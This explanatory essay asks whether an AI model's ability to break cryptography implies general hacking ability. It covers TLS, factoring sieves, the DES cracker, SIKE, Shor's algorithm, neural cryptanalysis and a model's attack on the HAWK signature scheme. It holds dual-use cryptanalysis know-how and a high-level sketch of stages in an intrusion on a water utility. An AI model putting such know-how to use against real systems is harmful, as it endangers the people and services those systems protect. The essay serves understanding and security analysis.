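# Does the ability to break cryptography imply general AI cyber capability?

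## What does it mean to break cryptography, and what does it mean to break into a network?

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep data secret and to prove who sent it. Card payments, private messages, software updates and remote logins all rely on it. A particular method for doing this, such as the cipher AES or the signature method RSA, is called a cryptographic scheme, and cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat schemes. Until recently, a small community of human specialists did nearly all cryptanalysis, but in 2026 AI models began doing it too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the AI company's model Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on two schemes. In December, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects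 the internet.

Many people then concluded that a system that can break cryptography can attack anything. In one Substack post, the commentator Graham Lovelace went from discussing weakened encryption to discussing "our ... ENTIRE way of life" and keeping cash, a wind-up radio and candles at home. After a rumour spread on social media that AI had cracked encryption, Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* explained that the discovery then in the news left messaging, banking apps and logins as secure as before.

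The inference from breaking cryptography to general cyber capability seems more plausible when the words "break" and "attack" are used loosely. People make it because cryptography protects so much of what happens on a network that anyone who can defeat it seems able to get in anywhere.

### One visit to a secure website

When someone opens their bank's website from a café, the request crosses the café's Wi-Fi, an internet provider's equipment and perhaps an undersea cable, and anyone along the route can copy it. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson writes in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) that the padlock in the browser shows the device is setting up a secure connection, which will make the copies gibberish. The browser and bank set up this connection by following a protocol called Transport Layer Security. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) specifies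 that the protocol should keep data secret and unaltered and prove the server's identity, even if an attacker controls the entire network between the two ends.

The browser and the bank start with no shared secret, and everything they send is public. They create a secret by key agreement. In a toy version, both sides publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The browser picks a private number, 3, computes 5^3 = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The bank picks 9 and sends the remainder of 5^9, which is 11. The browser then raises 11 to the power 3, the bank raises 10 to the power 9, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 20, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 10 and 11. The obvious way to work out 20 from these is to recover one of the private numbers, which takes a minute of trial and error with numbers this small. With suitably chosen numbers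 hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a way to do it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

Nearly everything after this exchange is encrypted, but the browser does not yet know who holds the other copy of the key. Someone on the café's Wi-Fi could have answered in the bank's place. So the bank sends a certificate, in which an outside company vouches that a public key belongs to this web address. The bank also signs the whole conversation so far, using a private key that it never shares, and the browser checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. Finally, each side sends a short code computed from the shared secret and every earlier message, which lets the other side detect any tampering.

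The account pages are sent only after this, and they are encrypted with a different kind of scheme. This is commonly the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2001. AES is symmetric cryptography, meaning that both parties hold the same secret key. Key agreement and signatures are public-key cryptography, in which each party publishes one value and keeps a matching one private.

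New mathematics threatens public-key cryptography more than symmetric cryptography. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that a symmetric cipher only needs to scramble its input thoroughly, and there are so many ways to do this that a single trick is unlikely to break them all. A public-key scheme needs an operation with enough structure for strangers to agree on a secret over a public channel, and mathematicians know only a few of those. One family is already broken in principle. In 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient way to factor large numbers, the problem behind RSA, on a quantum computer, though nobody has yet built one large enough to do it. Cryptographers responded by designing new schemes, known as post-quantum cryptography.

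Those schemes are already in everyday use. Over two-thirds of browser traffic to the internet company Cloudflare's network has post-quantum encryption, according to its *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026), which is about a US executive order on the changeover. Web software has settled on a hybrid of an older elliptic-curve key agreement and ML-KEM, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. To read such a connection by mathematics alone, an attacker must break either both of these or the symmetric cipher that encrypts the data. Adoption of post-quantum signatures is well behind, and they are still at the pilot stage in Cloudflare's own systems. Internet encryption therefore combines several schemes, and any break is of a particular scheme.

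### How much work an attack takes, and what the attacker must already have

Cryptanalysts measure an attack by the number of operations it takes, written as a power of two. The baseline is brute force, which the Open University describes as trying every possible key until one yields intelligible data. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work, so half of 2^128 is 2^127, not 2^64, which is the square root of 2^128.

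Anthropic's researchers ran the attack from one of their two results to completion, which gives a sense of how much computation is involved. The attack targets HAWK, a digital signature scheme that is a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures. Cryptographers had estimated that recovering a key from its smallest version, HAWK-256, would take 2^64 operations, and Mythos found a way to do it in 2^38. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code Anthropic released is expected to run in three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Running times for larger attacks can be estimated by multiplying that figure.

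| Operations | Time on the same server |
|---|---|
| 2^38 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| 2^64 | about 28,000 years |
| 2^128 | about 5 × 10^23 years |

The figures are rough, since an "operation" is a different piece of work in each scheme. This matters somewhat for 2^64, which a million such servers would finish in about ten days. That would be hugely expensive, but a government could afford it. 2^128 is out of reach whatever the exact figure, because a million servers, each a million times faster than this one, would need around 500 billion years, nearly forty times the age of the universe.

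Besides computing operations, every attack requires some access to the system under attack, which newspaper accounts tend to omit. The ciphertext-only setting is the hardest for the attacker, who has only encrypted data, such as traffic from a tapped cable. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can choose messages, have the defender encrypt them under the secret key, and study the results. Cryptographers prefer to assume this much access because a scheme that withstands an attacker with more access will also withstand one with less.

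The same generous assumptions about the attacker's access can make an attack useless in practice. Anthropic's other result, on a cut-down version of AES, builds on earlier work that assumes 2^105 chosen plaintexts. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the attacker would need the victim to encrypt about 6 × 10^32 bytes. At a terabyte per second, the encryption alone would take about 20 trillion years. Anthropic calls the attack completely impractical.

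### Four meanings of "broken"

In academic cryptography, breaking a cipher means finding any weakness that an attacker can exploit with less effort than brute force, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*. By that standard AES-128 has been broken since 2011, when researchers published an attack on the full cipher that needs about 2^126.1 operations, compared with 2^128 for brute force. The attack reduces the work by a factor of less than four, which still leaves more than anyone could finish, and AES stayed in widespread use. The quantum method that Anthropic published at the end of November 2026 against the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reduces only the theoretical work. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would take more operations than there are atoms in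 the universe.

A researcher can also attack a weakened version of a scheme. AES-128 puts each block of data through the same scrambling step, or round, ten times. Mythos made the best attack of its type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. Cryptanalysts study such versions to gauge the real cipher's safety margin, since attacks usually get much harder with each extra round.

An attack on a weakened cipher can still be practical to run. LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on a version reduced to 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos found an attack on the 13-round version that needs fewer than 2^30 messages, about 17 gigabytes of data, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anyone with the right access could carry it out today, but it would not work against a device that runs all 24 rounds.

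Most readers take "broken" to mean that an attacker can recover the secret key of the full scheme, at real key sizes, on real computers. The clearest recent case is SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that had passed NIST's early tests when researchers showed in 2022 that an ordinary PC could break it in about an hour. The attack on HAWK-256 comes close, since it defeats the complete algorithm and can be run to completion, but only for this small version. The new method still takes exponential time, meaning that the work multiplies as the keys grow, so larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. Neither SIKE nor HAWK had become a standard, and NIST runs its contests to find such weaknesses before schemes are adopted.

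SIKE, HAWK and AES all had, or may have had, mathematical flaws. An implementation flaw, by contrast, is a mistake in the software or hardware that carries out a sound scheme. Schneier warned about these in *Risks of Relying on Cryptography* (1999). One researcher had defeated RSA-signed messages in a common format without factoring anything, by exploiting how programs used RSA. Other systems had strong ciphers but weak random number generators, which left far fewer possible keys than the key length suggested, few enough for an attacker to search. Before its cryptanalysis work, Mythos had found implementation flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption.

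Implementation flaws should be distinguished from mathematical breaks, partly because they are repaired differently. A programmer can correct faulty code and users can install the update, but a mathematical break affects every correct implementation of a scheme and can only be fixed by replacing the scheme. AI Frontiers notes that, by NIST's estimate, such replacements have historically taken 10 to 20 years. The two also require different skills. Finding a hidden symmetry in HAWK takes algebra, whereas finding a flaw in an encryption library involves reading code for mistakes, as it would with a web server or a video player.

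### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a network and the steps that follow it. Security teams divide it into stages in various ways, and five are enough here. For example, an attacker who wants to disrupt a town's water supply might target the controllers that run the pumps. These controllers are operational technology (computers that control physical processes), and they are usually some distance inside the utility's network.

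| Stage | What the attacker does | Where cryptography is an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Learns which utility, machines, software and staff are within reach | Hardly anywhere; much of this is public |
| Entry | Gets a first foothold, for example with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw in a program that faces the internet | Signatures protect remote logins and software updates; encryption protects passwords on their way to the server |
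| Gaining privileges | Turns an ordinary user's account into an administrator's | Sometimes, where the system stores passwords in scrambled form or issues login tokens under a secret key |
| Moving through the network | Goes from the office computers to the machines that control the pumps | Encrypted internal connections and login keys, though a stolen key opens these as well as a computed one |
| Causing an effect | Changes pump settings, locks files for ransom or copies data out | Encrypted files resist copying; controllers resist false commands only if they check who sent them |

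Cryptography appears in most of these rows, so a serious break would have practical consequences. It hinders attackers mainly by verifying identity. Cloudflare warns that a future quantum computer could break signatures, which would let an adversary forge certificates to impersonate servers, sign malicious code or get into systems without authorisation. All of these would be valuable to the attacker at the water utility.

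But cryptography is only one of several defenses in each row, and it protects less than the padlock suggests. Under Rescorla's specification, data on the channel is visible only to the endpoints, but the specification doesn't guarantee that the endpoints themselves are secure. An intruder who controls the engineer's laptop can read what the engineer reads after the laptop decrypts it, without breaking the encryption.

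Breaking the cryptography also doesn't complete the other steps in the row. An attacker who can forge the signature of the company that supplies the pump controllers still has to find out which company that is, write a malicious update that runs on its hardware, get the update to the right machine, and know enough about the plant to do damage before an operator steps in. The forged signature helps only when the controller checks where the update came from.

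Cyber capability here means the ability to carry out every stage of an attack, from choosing a target to causing an effect. Someone who excels at one stage has only part of this capability. The definition is deliberately demanding because "can attack anything" is a claim about the whole sequence.

### Who or what did the breaking

The word "system" in the inference is as ambiguous as "break". It could mean a specialised tool, a program or machine built for one kind of computation, such as factoring integers. It could also mean a general AI model, which can take on many kinds of task, including writing and using specialised tools.

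The HAWK result involved both a general AI model and a specialised tool. The model, Mythos, spent about 60 hours reading the literature, trying ideas, running experiments and writing code to check its own attack. The tool is the code that Anthropic published afterwards, which only recovers HAWK-256 keys. Both can break HAWK-256. A server running the code could break it too, without having any general hacking ability. So anything we learn about Mythos from the break comes from how Mythos found it.

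### Three claims inside one inference

The statement "It can break cryptography, so it can attack anything" combines three claims that need different evidence.

The logical claim is that the ability to break cryptography includes the ability to break into a network, just as the ability to run a marathon includes the ability to run a mile. Anything that could break a scheme but not carry out an intrusion would refute this claim. The HAWK-256 code is such an exception, since it cannot look for a target or send an email. Someone could reasonably reply that the claim was meant to cover only intelligent systems, not mere programs. But that reply gives up the logical claim, because the conclusion then depends on the system's intelligence, and the break is a sign of that intelligence.

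The practical claim is that a break supplies what an attack needs. It doesn't matter here whether an AI model, a mathematician or a factoring machine produced the break, because the question is what an attacker could do with it. That depends on which scheme failed and in which of the four senses, what access the attack requires, and whether that scheme was what kept this attacker out of this target. The seven-round AES attack is of no use to any attacker. A way to forge the signatures on widely used software updates with little computation would be very useful to attackers who already knew how to carry out the rest of the attack.

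The evidential claim is that learning that a system has achieved a break raises the probability that it has cyber capability. This could hold even though the logical claim is false, just as a good chess player may be more likely than average to be good at mathematics although chess contains no algebra. It could also hold where the practical claim fails. Breaking a scheme that nobody uses gives an attacker nothing, but it might still be an alarming sign of what the model can do.

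A factoring program's success is no evidence that it can break into a network, because we already know everything the program does. For a general AI model, the inference is initially somewhat plausible, because the HAWK attack took long, patient technical work and fluent programming, which are also useful in an intrusion. Mythos is consistent with this, since Anthropic had shown it finding and exploiting flaws in almost every piece of software that researchers pointed it at before the company reported any new mathematics from it. But Mythos is only one model, and its hacking ability was public knowledge before the break, so the break did not reveal it. To work out how much a break should raise estimates of a model's intrusion ability, we would need cryptanalysis and intrusion scores for many models, including some that are good at only one of the two.

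## How do specialised codebreaking tools work, and why can they do nothing else?

For decades before the code that recovers HAWK-256 keys, people built programs and machines that each defeated a single cryptographic scheme or solved the one mathematical problem behind it. The best-known ones factor integers, because RSA can be broken that way. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key.

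### Factoring 1649 with a sieve

Suppose a toy RSA key contains the number 1649. Dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would soon turn up a factor. But if the number has 250 digits, its smaller prime factor can have 125 digits, and no computer could get that far. Modern factoring programs instead look for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored, here 1649.

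When that happens, 1649 divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). Each of the two prime factors of 1649 must therefore divide x − y or x + y. If each bracket is divisible by just one of them, the greatest common divisor of x − y and 1649 is a prime factor of 1649. Euclid's algorithm computes greatest common divisors almost instantly, even for numbers with thousands of digits.

The search starts just above the square root of 1649, about 40.6, because the squares of the numbers there are only slightly larger than 1649.

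| Number | Its square minus 1649 | Prime factors of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 32 | 2^5 |
| 42 | 115 | 5 × 23 |
| 43 | 200 | 2^3 × 5^2 |

None of the three remainders (32, 115 and 200) is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400, which is 80². A number is a square when every prime factor appears an even number of times. The prime 2 appears five times in 32 and three times in 200, for a total of eight, and 5 appears twice in 200. The remainder 115 can't be used because it has a factor of 23, and nothing else in the table does.

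So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. The product 41 × 43 is 1763, which leaves a remainder of 114, so x is 114 and y is 80. Their difference is 34, and the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 is 17, which gives 1649 = 17 × 97.

A larger number needs far more remainders, and only those whose prime factors are all small are likely to combine. Mathematicians call such numbers smooth, and the program finds them with a sieve. In the table, 5 divides the remainders for 42 and 43. It will also divide those for 47 and 48, 52 and 53, and so on every five entries. The program can therefore mark every entry that 5 divides without doing any division, then repeat this for the other small primes. Entries that collect enough marks are smooth. The program turns each into a row of zeros and ones that records whether each prime appears an even or odd number of times. Standard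 linear algebra then finds rows that combine to give only even counts. Once there are more rows than primes, such a combination must exist.

This method is the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981. The work it requires grows steeply with the size of the number. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), a paper on running the method on graphics chips, lists the times of an earlier program on ordinary processors. A 100-digit number took 0.96 core-hours (one processor core working for about an hour) and a 150-digit number took 11,664. Every extra ten digits multiplied the work by six or seven. The new program handles small numbers quickly, factoring the same 100-digit number in 51 seconds on one data-centre chip, according to Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* page. Better hardware of this kind lets the method factor numbers a few dozen digits longer, but the work still grows just as steeply.

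### The number field sieve and RSA-250

Beyond about 100 digits, a related method called the number field sieve is faster than the quadratic sieve. The quadratic sieve's remainders are roughly half as long as the number to be factored, and long numbers are rarely smooth. The number field sieve works with shorter numbers. It uses two number systems, the ordinary integers and an extended system that also contains a root of a carefully chosen polynomial. For each pair of small integers, the program computes one value in each system and keeps the pair if both values are smooth. Two moderately long numbers are more likely to both be smooth than one very long number is to be smooth. The method then finishes as in the 1649 example, with linear algebra, two squares with the same remainder, and a greatest common divisor.

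In February 2020 a team used this method to factor RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a list of challenges that the company RSA Security began publishing in 1991. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reports that the computation took roughly 2,700 core-years, with 2,450 spent on sieving and 250 on linear algebra. The last step, extracting the square roots, took only hours. The computation ran on tens of thousands of machines for a few months, according to the announcement, *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Anyone can check the answer instantly by multiplying the two primes.

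That record stood for six years and was then broken twice in one month. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, gives the following figures. The names are confusing because some give a number's length in decimal digits and others in bits, as *New RSA number factored* explains.

| Number | Length in bits | Date | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | about 900 core-years |
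| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

A GPU-year is one graphics chip working for a year. A graphics chip does far more of this work in that time than a processor core, so the last two rows are not directly comparable with the first two. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 and estimated the cost at about $400,000. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he would expect RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. Stephen Weis then published the factors of the 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (2026). In November, Lu factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

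*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis had help from a general AI model, Anthropic's Claude, which adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips. The computation then took ten days. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the 2026 records to faster engineering, not new mathematics. Like the original software, the adapted program only takes in an integer and outputs its factors.

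Websites now commonly use 2,048-bit RSA keys. *Is RSA broken?* uses the formula for how the number field sieve's work grows to estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896. That comes to roughly a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. Older 1,024-bit keys are much easier to break, at about 30 times the work of RSA-896. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, have since found ways to attack these keys with less computation.

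The estimate of a trillion GPU-years holds only if the best published method is the best method, which became doubtful in December 2026. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in the mathematics of schemes now in use. The companies are withholding the details, but they said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. So nobody outside a small group can say with confidence how hard RSA-2048 is to break. But if a shortcut exists, a program that carries it out would be another specialised tool, which would take a public key and return the private key.

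The sieve can be adapted to one related problem, the discrete logarithm. In the toy key agreement described earlier, this means recovering the private number 3 from the public remainder 10. Boudot and colleagues used a version of the sieve on discrete logarithms, but they had to rework several stages. The sieve is useless against AES because AES contains no large number to factor and no discrete logarithm to find.

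### One machine for one cipher

The number field sieve needs clever mathematics and a great deal of computing. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine that needed almost no mathematics. The machine attacked the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a symmetric cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977 and that banks still relied on. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows about 7 × 10^16 possibilities, and the group wanted to prove that this was too few.

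The machine cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second. Each of its custom chips held many identical search circuits. A circuit decrypted a block of data with a starting key and checked whether every byte of the result was a character that might occur in the message. If not, it added one to the key and tried again. An ordinary computer then examined the few keys that passed. Trying every key would have taken about nine days, but in July 1998 the machine found the key to a public challenge message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. Six months later, the machine and a network of volunteers' computers found the key to another message in just over 22 hours.

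The machine broke the full DES cipher but could not have attacked any other, because its designers had built the steps of DES into its chips.

### The attack on SIKE

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru's 2022 attack on SIKE took an hour on an ordinary PC, according to AI Frontiers. It needed so little computing because the two mathematicians had found a way to check a guess piece by piece.

In SIKE, a private key is a path through a huge network of elliptic curves, and the public key includes the curve where the path ends. Finding a path between two curves is very hard. But SIKE's public keys also showed where the secret path sends certain points on the starting curve, because the other party needed this information to complete the key agreement. Cryptographers had worried about these extra points for years without finding a way to exploit them fully.

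Castryck and Decru saw that a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 could turn the points into a test. The attacker guesses a small part of the path, uses the points to combine two curves into a two-dimensional object, and checks whether a particular map splits that object back into two curves. The object splits if the guess is right and almost never does otherwise. In the smallest version of SIKE, one party's path has 137 steps with three choices at each. An attacker trying whole paths would face 3^137 of them, but the test lets the attacker find the path a little at a time, in a few hundred tests.

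The attack program takes a SIKE public key and outputs the private key. It fails even against some other schemes that also use paths between elliptic curves, such as CSIDH, because they do not publish the extra points that the attack's test needs.

### Shor's algorithm

A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would factor numbers far beyond the reach of any sieve, although its last step is the one already used on 1649. The algorithm relies on a repeating pattern. When successive powers of 2 are divided by 1649, the remainders begin 2, 4, 8, 16 and reach 1 at the 48th power, after which the sequence repeats. Halfway through, 2^24 leaves 290. Since 2^48 leaves 1, the square of 290 also leaves 1. So 290 and 1 are a pair of numbers whose squares leave the same remainder, and the greatest common divisor of 290 − 1 and 1649 is 17, a factor of 1649.

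With a real RSA key, the number of steps before the pattern repeats can be hundreds of digits long, and there is no known way for an ordinary computer to find that number in reasonable time. A quantum computer can put its memory into a combination of a vast number of exponents and compute the corresponding remainders together. A measurement gives only one result, so the algorithm first applies a step called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most possible results cancel out. The results that remain reveal how often the pattern repeats. A similar procedure finds discrete logarithms, including those that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on.

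The obstacle is hardware, because quantum bits, or qubits, make frequent errors and a machine needs many physical qubits to get one reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million noisy qubits. Gidney's 2025 estimate, which *Is RSA broken?* cites, is under a million. In March 2026 a team at Google estimated that breaking 256-bit elliptic curves would take fewer than 500,000. The estimates have fallen quickly because researchers have found better circuits and error correction. Actual machines are far behind, and *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored on quantum hardware in this way.

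A large quantum computer could do more than break codes. It could also simulate molecules, for example. But Shor's algorithm works only where there is a repeating pattern to find. For AES, the best general quantum method is still a search through keys, although it needs only about the square root of the usual number of tries.

### Tools that learn their own attack

People had worked out every step of these attacks before a machine carried them out. Someone could therefore object that the sieve and the DES machine don't really have the ability to break cryptography, because that ability belongs to whoever finds the attack and the machine only does the arithmetic. Narrow machine learning makes it harder to separate codebreaking from hacking, because the machine finds part of the attack itself.

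*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) credits Aron Gohr with starting one line of this work in 2019. He targeted Speck, a small cipher from the US National Security Agency, in the version that encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. A standard way to study such a cipher is to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and see how the difference spreads. Gohr chose one difference and trained a neural network on about ten million pairs of encrypted blocks. Half the pairs came from messages with that difference, and the other half had no such relation. The network, a type of tool cryptographers call a distinguisher, takes in the 64 bits of a pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the pair is to belong to the first group.

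The network was right about 93% of the time on five rounds of Speck and about 62% on seven, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures were slightly better than the best statistics on differences alone could achieve. Gohr then wrote a search program around the network that recovered keys from an 11-round version in about 2^38 operations, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack. It is of no use against the full 22 rounds. The best published attack that Fluri and colleagues list reaches 14 rounds and needs about 2^60 operations.

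The network had found something that people had missed. In 2021 Adrien Benamira and colleagues analysed it and concluded that it was also detecting differences in the two rounds before the last. They wrote a program without a neural network that did nearly as well. So in a small way Gohr's network did cryptanalysis. But Gohr had chosen the cipher, the difference and the question, and a different cipher requires training a new network.

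In 2022, Emily Wenger and colleagues attacked a problem called learning with errors, versions of which underlie ML-KEM. In a toy case, the secret is (1, 0, 1) and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. The owner publishes a random list, such as (5, 7, 11), along with the value 17, which is 5 × 1 + 7 × 0 + 11 × 1 = 16 plus a small deliberate error of 1. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret from a few such equations using school algebra. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, no known method solves the problem in practice.

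Wenger's team trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on many equations that shared one secret. Given an equation's list of numbers, the network predicts its value. If the predictions become accurate, the network must contain information about the secret. A separate program can extract this information by feeding the network lists that are zero everywhere except in one position. If the prediction stays near zero, the secret probably has a 0 in that position.

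The first version recovered secrets of up to 128 entries, with only three or four ones. By 2024, its successors had reached 1,024 entries, still mostly zeros. ML-KEM's secrets have a wider mix of values, which makes them much harder to recover this way. The best known attacks on ML-KEM are still far from practical, according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) from CIRG, a group of cryptographers that reviews reported breaks.

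In the basic form of this attack, the trained network can recover only one secret. Finding a second person's key requires gathering that person's equations and training again. A language model with the same basic architecture can write an essay or a computer program. The difference comes from training, since a transformer trained only on lists of numbers with a common secret has no data from which to learn about computers or people.

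A third group of networks is used to attack hardware by exploiting flaws in how encryption is implemented. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, so an attacker with a probe on the chip can record hundreds or thousands of power measurements, called a trace, while it encrypts. The network takes in the trace and commonly outputs 256 probabilities, one for each possible value of a byte inside the computation. Since the attacker usually knows the message, each value corresponds to a particular key byte, and combining the results from many traces identifies the right one.

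These networks are fragile. Fluri and colleagues cite separate research on chips that randomly vary their timing and on moving a network from one device to another. Two chips of the same model differ enough that a network trained on the first can do badly on the second. Other research looks at reusing a single network design for several schemes, which saves the designer effort, but the network still needs training on traces from each kind of target.

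### Why the skill does not carry over

Suppose the attacker who wants to reach the pump controllers at a town's water utility has a program that factors 2,048-bit numbers in a minute. Someone must still find out which of the utility's systems use RSA, obtain the right public key, and extract the integer to give to the program. Once the program returns two primes, someone must turn them into a private key, work out what that key gives access to, and use it. The program does none of these steps. Its memory holds smooth numbers and rows of zeros and ones, and nothing in it represents a server, a password or a pump. With a thousand times more computing power, the program could factor longer numbers, but it still couldn't do the other steps.

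The fixed input and output format only partly explains why these tools can do nothing else, because a language model also has a fixed format, with text as both input and output. But text can be an email to an employee, a command to a server or the source code of a new program. When software runs the command and returns the response as more text, the model can react to it. A factoring program outputs two prime numbers, which can't do any of those jobs. The format is therefore enough to rule out intrusion by a factoring program or by Gohr's network, but we can infer little from it about a general AI model.

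Codebreaking tools don't choose their goals, but that is also only part of the reason they can do nothing else. The DES machine would have spent 56 hours on a message whether it was worthless or a bank transfer. Computer worms don't choose their goals either, yet they have spread through networks around the world because their programmers wrote the steps of an intrusion into them. Specialised tools can therefore be hacking tools, but codebreaking tools are not, because nobody put those steps in and nothing in their operation or training would produce them.

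The biggest gap between these tools and general cyber capability is that people had already formulated the problem the tools solve. Long before anyone ran a sieve on an RSA number, mathematicians had turned the task of reading someone's messages into finding the two prime factors of an integer, a problem with one right answer that anyone can check. Gohr and Wenger likewise decided what their networks should predict. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has no such problem to start from. A large part of the job is deciding what to look for and recognising when an odd response from a server is worth pursuing.

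### Solvers that accept almost any problem

Some tools are much more flexible than a factoring program, and they are the best candidates for an exception. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and either finds values that make the whole formula true or reports that there are none. Many kinds of problems can be written this way. To attack a cipher, an analyst writes its operations as a formula, fills in a known message and its encrypted version, and leaves the key bits as unknowns. If the solver finishes, it has found a key that fits. This sometimes works on ciphers with only a few rounds, but on full AES nobody has made it faster than trying keys one by one.

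Engineers use the same solvers to check chip designs, and security researchers use them to find flaws in software, so this is one kind of tool that serves both codebreaking and hacking. When researchers look for software flaws, the formula describes a path through a program, and the solution is an input that makes the program follow that path to a faulty line. In 2016 a system called Mayhem, which relied partly on this technique, won a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It found, exploited and patched flaws in previously unseen programs without human help.

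Lattice reduction is similarly versatile. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the algorithm turns a set of long arrows that generate the grid into shorter ones that generate the same grid. For example, repeated subtraction turns the arrows (5, 8) and (8, 13) into (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is easy in two dimensions but so hard in hundreds of dimensions that ML-KEM relies on the difficulty for its security. Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published the first efficient version in 1982, as part of a method for factoring polynomials. Others soon used it to break early public-key schemes, and in 1985 two mathematicians used it to disprove a nearly century-old conjecture in number theory.

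These tools show that a tool with a fixed form of input and output can have many uses, but each use needs its own translation, so codebreaking ability doesn't bring hacking ability with it. In Mayhem, other software turned machine code into formulas, turned the solutions back into inputs, and built working exploits from the resulting crashes. Without that software, the solver couldn't have attacked the contest's programs, just as it can't solve a timetabling problem that nobody has written as a formula. If we credited the solver with every ability that some translator could give it, we would also have to credit a bare processor with every ability that some program could give it, and the claim that codebreakers can hack would be empty.

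The logical claim that breaking cryptography includes being able to break into a network is therefore false. The DES machine is a stronger counterexample than the HAWK-256 code because it defeated a complete cipher that banks were using, yet it also could not carry out any stage of an intrusion. The claim is also false when limited to systems that discover attacks, since Gohr's network discovered a usable pattern in Speck but can only score pairs of encrypted blocks. With all of these tools, people chose the target, put the problem into a form the machine could handle, and decided what to do with the answer. How far the inference holds for a general AI model depends on how much of that work the model can do itself.

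## How do general AI models find weaknesses in cryptography?

The sieve, the DES machine and Gohr's network all needed people to set up the problem. General AI models can do much of this setup themselves, although people still usually choose the target. The best-documented example is the attack on HAWK, the post-quantum signature candidate, because Anthropic published the mathematics, the code and an account of how Claude Mythos Preview found it.

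### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is based on lattices, the regular grids of points that also underlie ML-KEM. In a two-dimensional toy version, the secret key is a pair of arrows, such as (2, 1) and (5, 3), that generates the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The owner publishes only the arrows' squared lengths, 5 and 34, and the number 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13, which fixes the angle between them. To forge a signature, an attacker needs a pair of whole-number arrows that gives the same three numbers. A different pair, such as (1, 2) and (3, 5), would sign equally well.

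Trial and error finds such a pair in a minute in two dimensions, but HAWK-256 uses 512 dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the puzzle as recognising that two lattices have the same shape when they look different. The best earlier attack was lattice reduction, which replaces long arrows with shorter ones. Its slow step is searching for the shortest arrow in part of the lattice, and the computation doubles with every three or four extra dimensions. HAWK's designers estimated that an attack on HAWK-256 would need searches in 211 dimensions, so lowering that number would save an attacker a great deal of computation.

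A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, and HAWK's lattices have a few known symmetries of this kind. In 2025 the cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that an attacker who found one more could recover the key by searching a lattice with half as many dimensions. But nobody knew how to find another symmetry from the public key.

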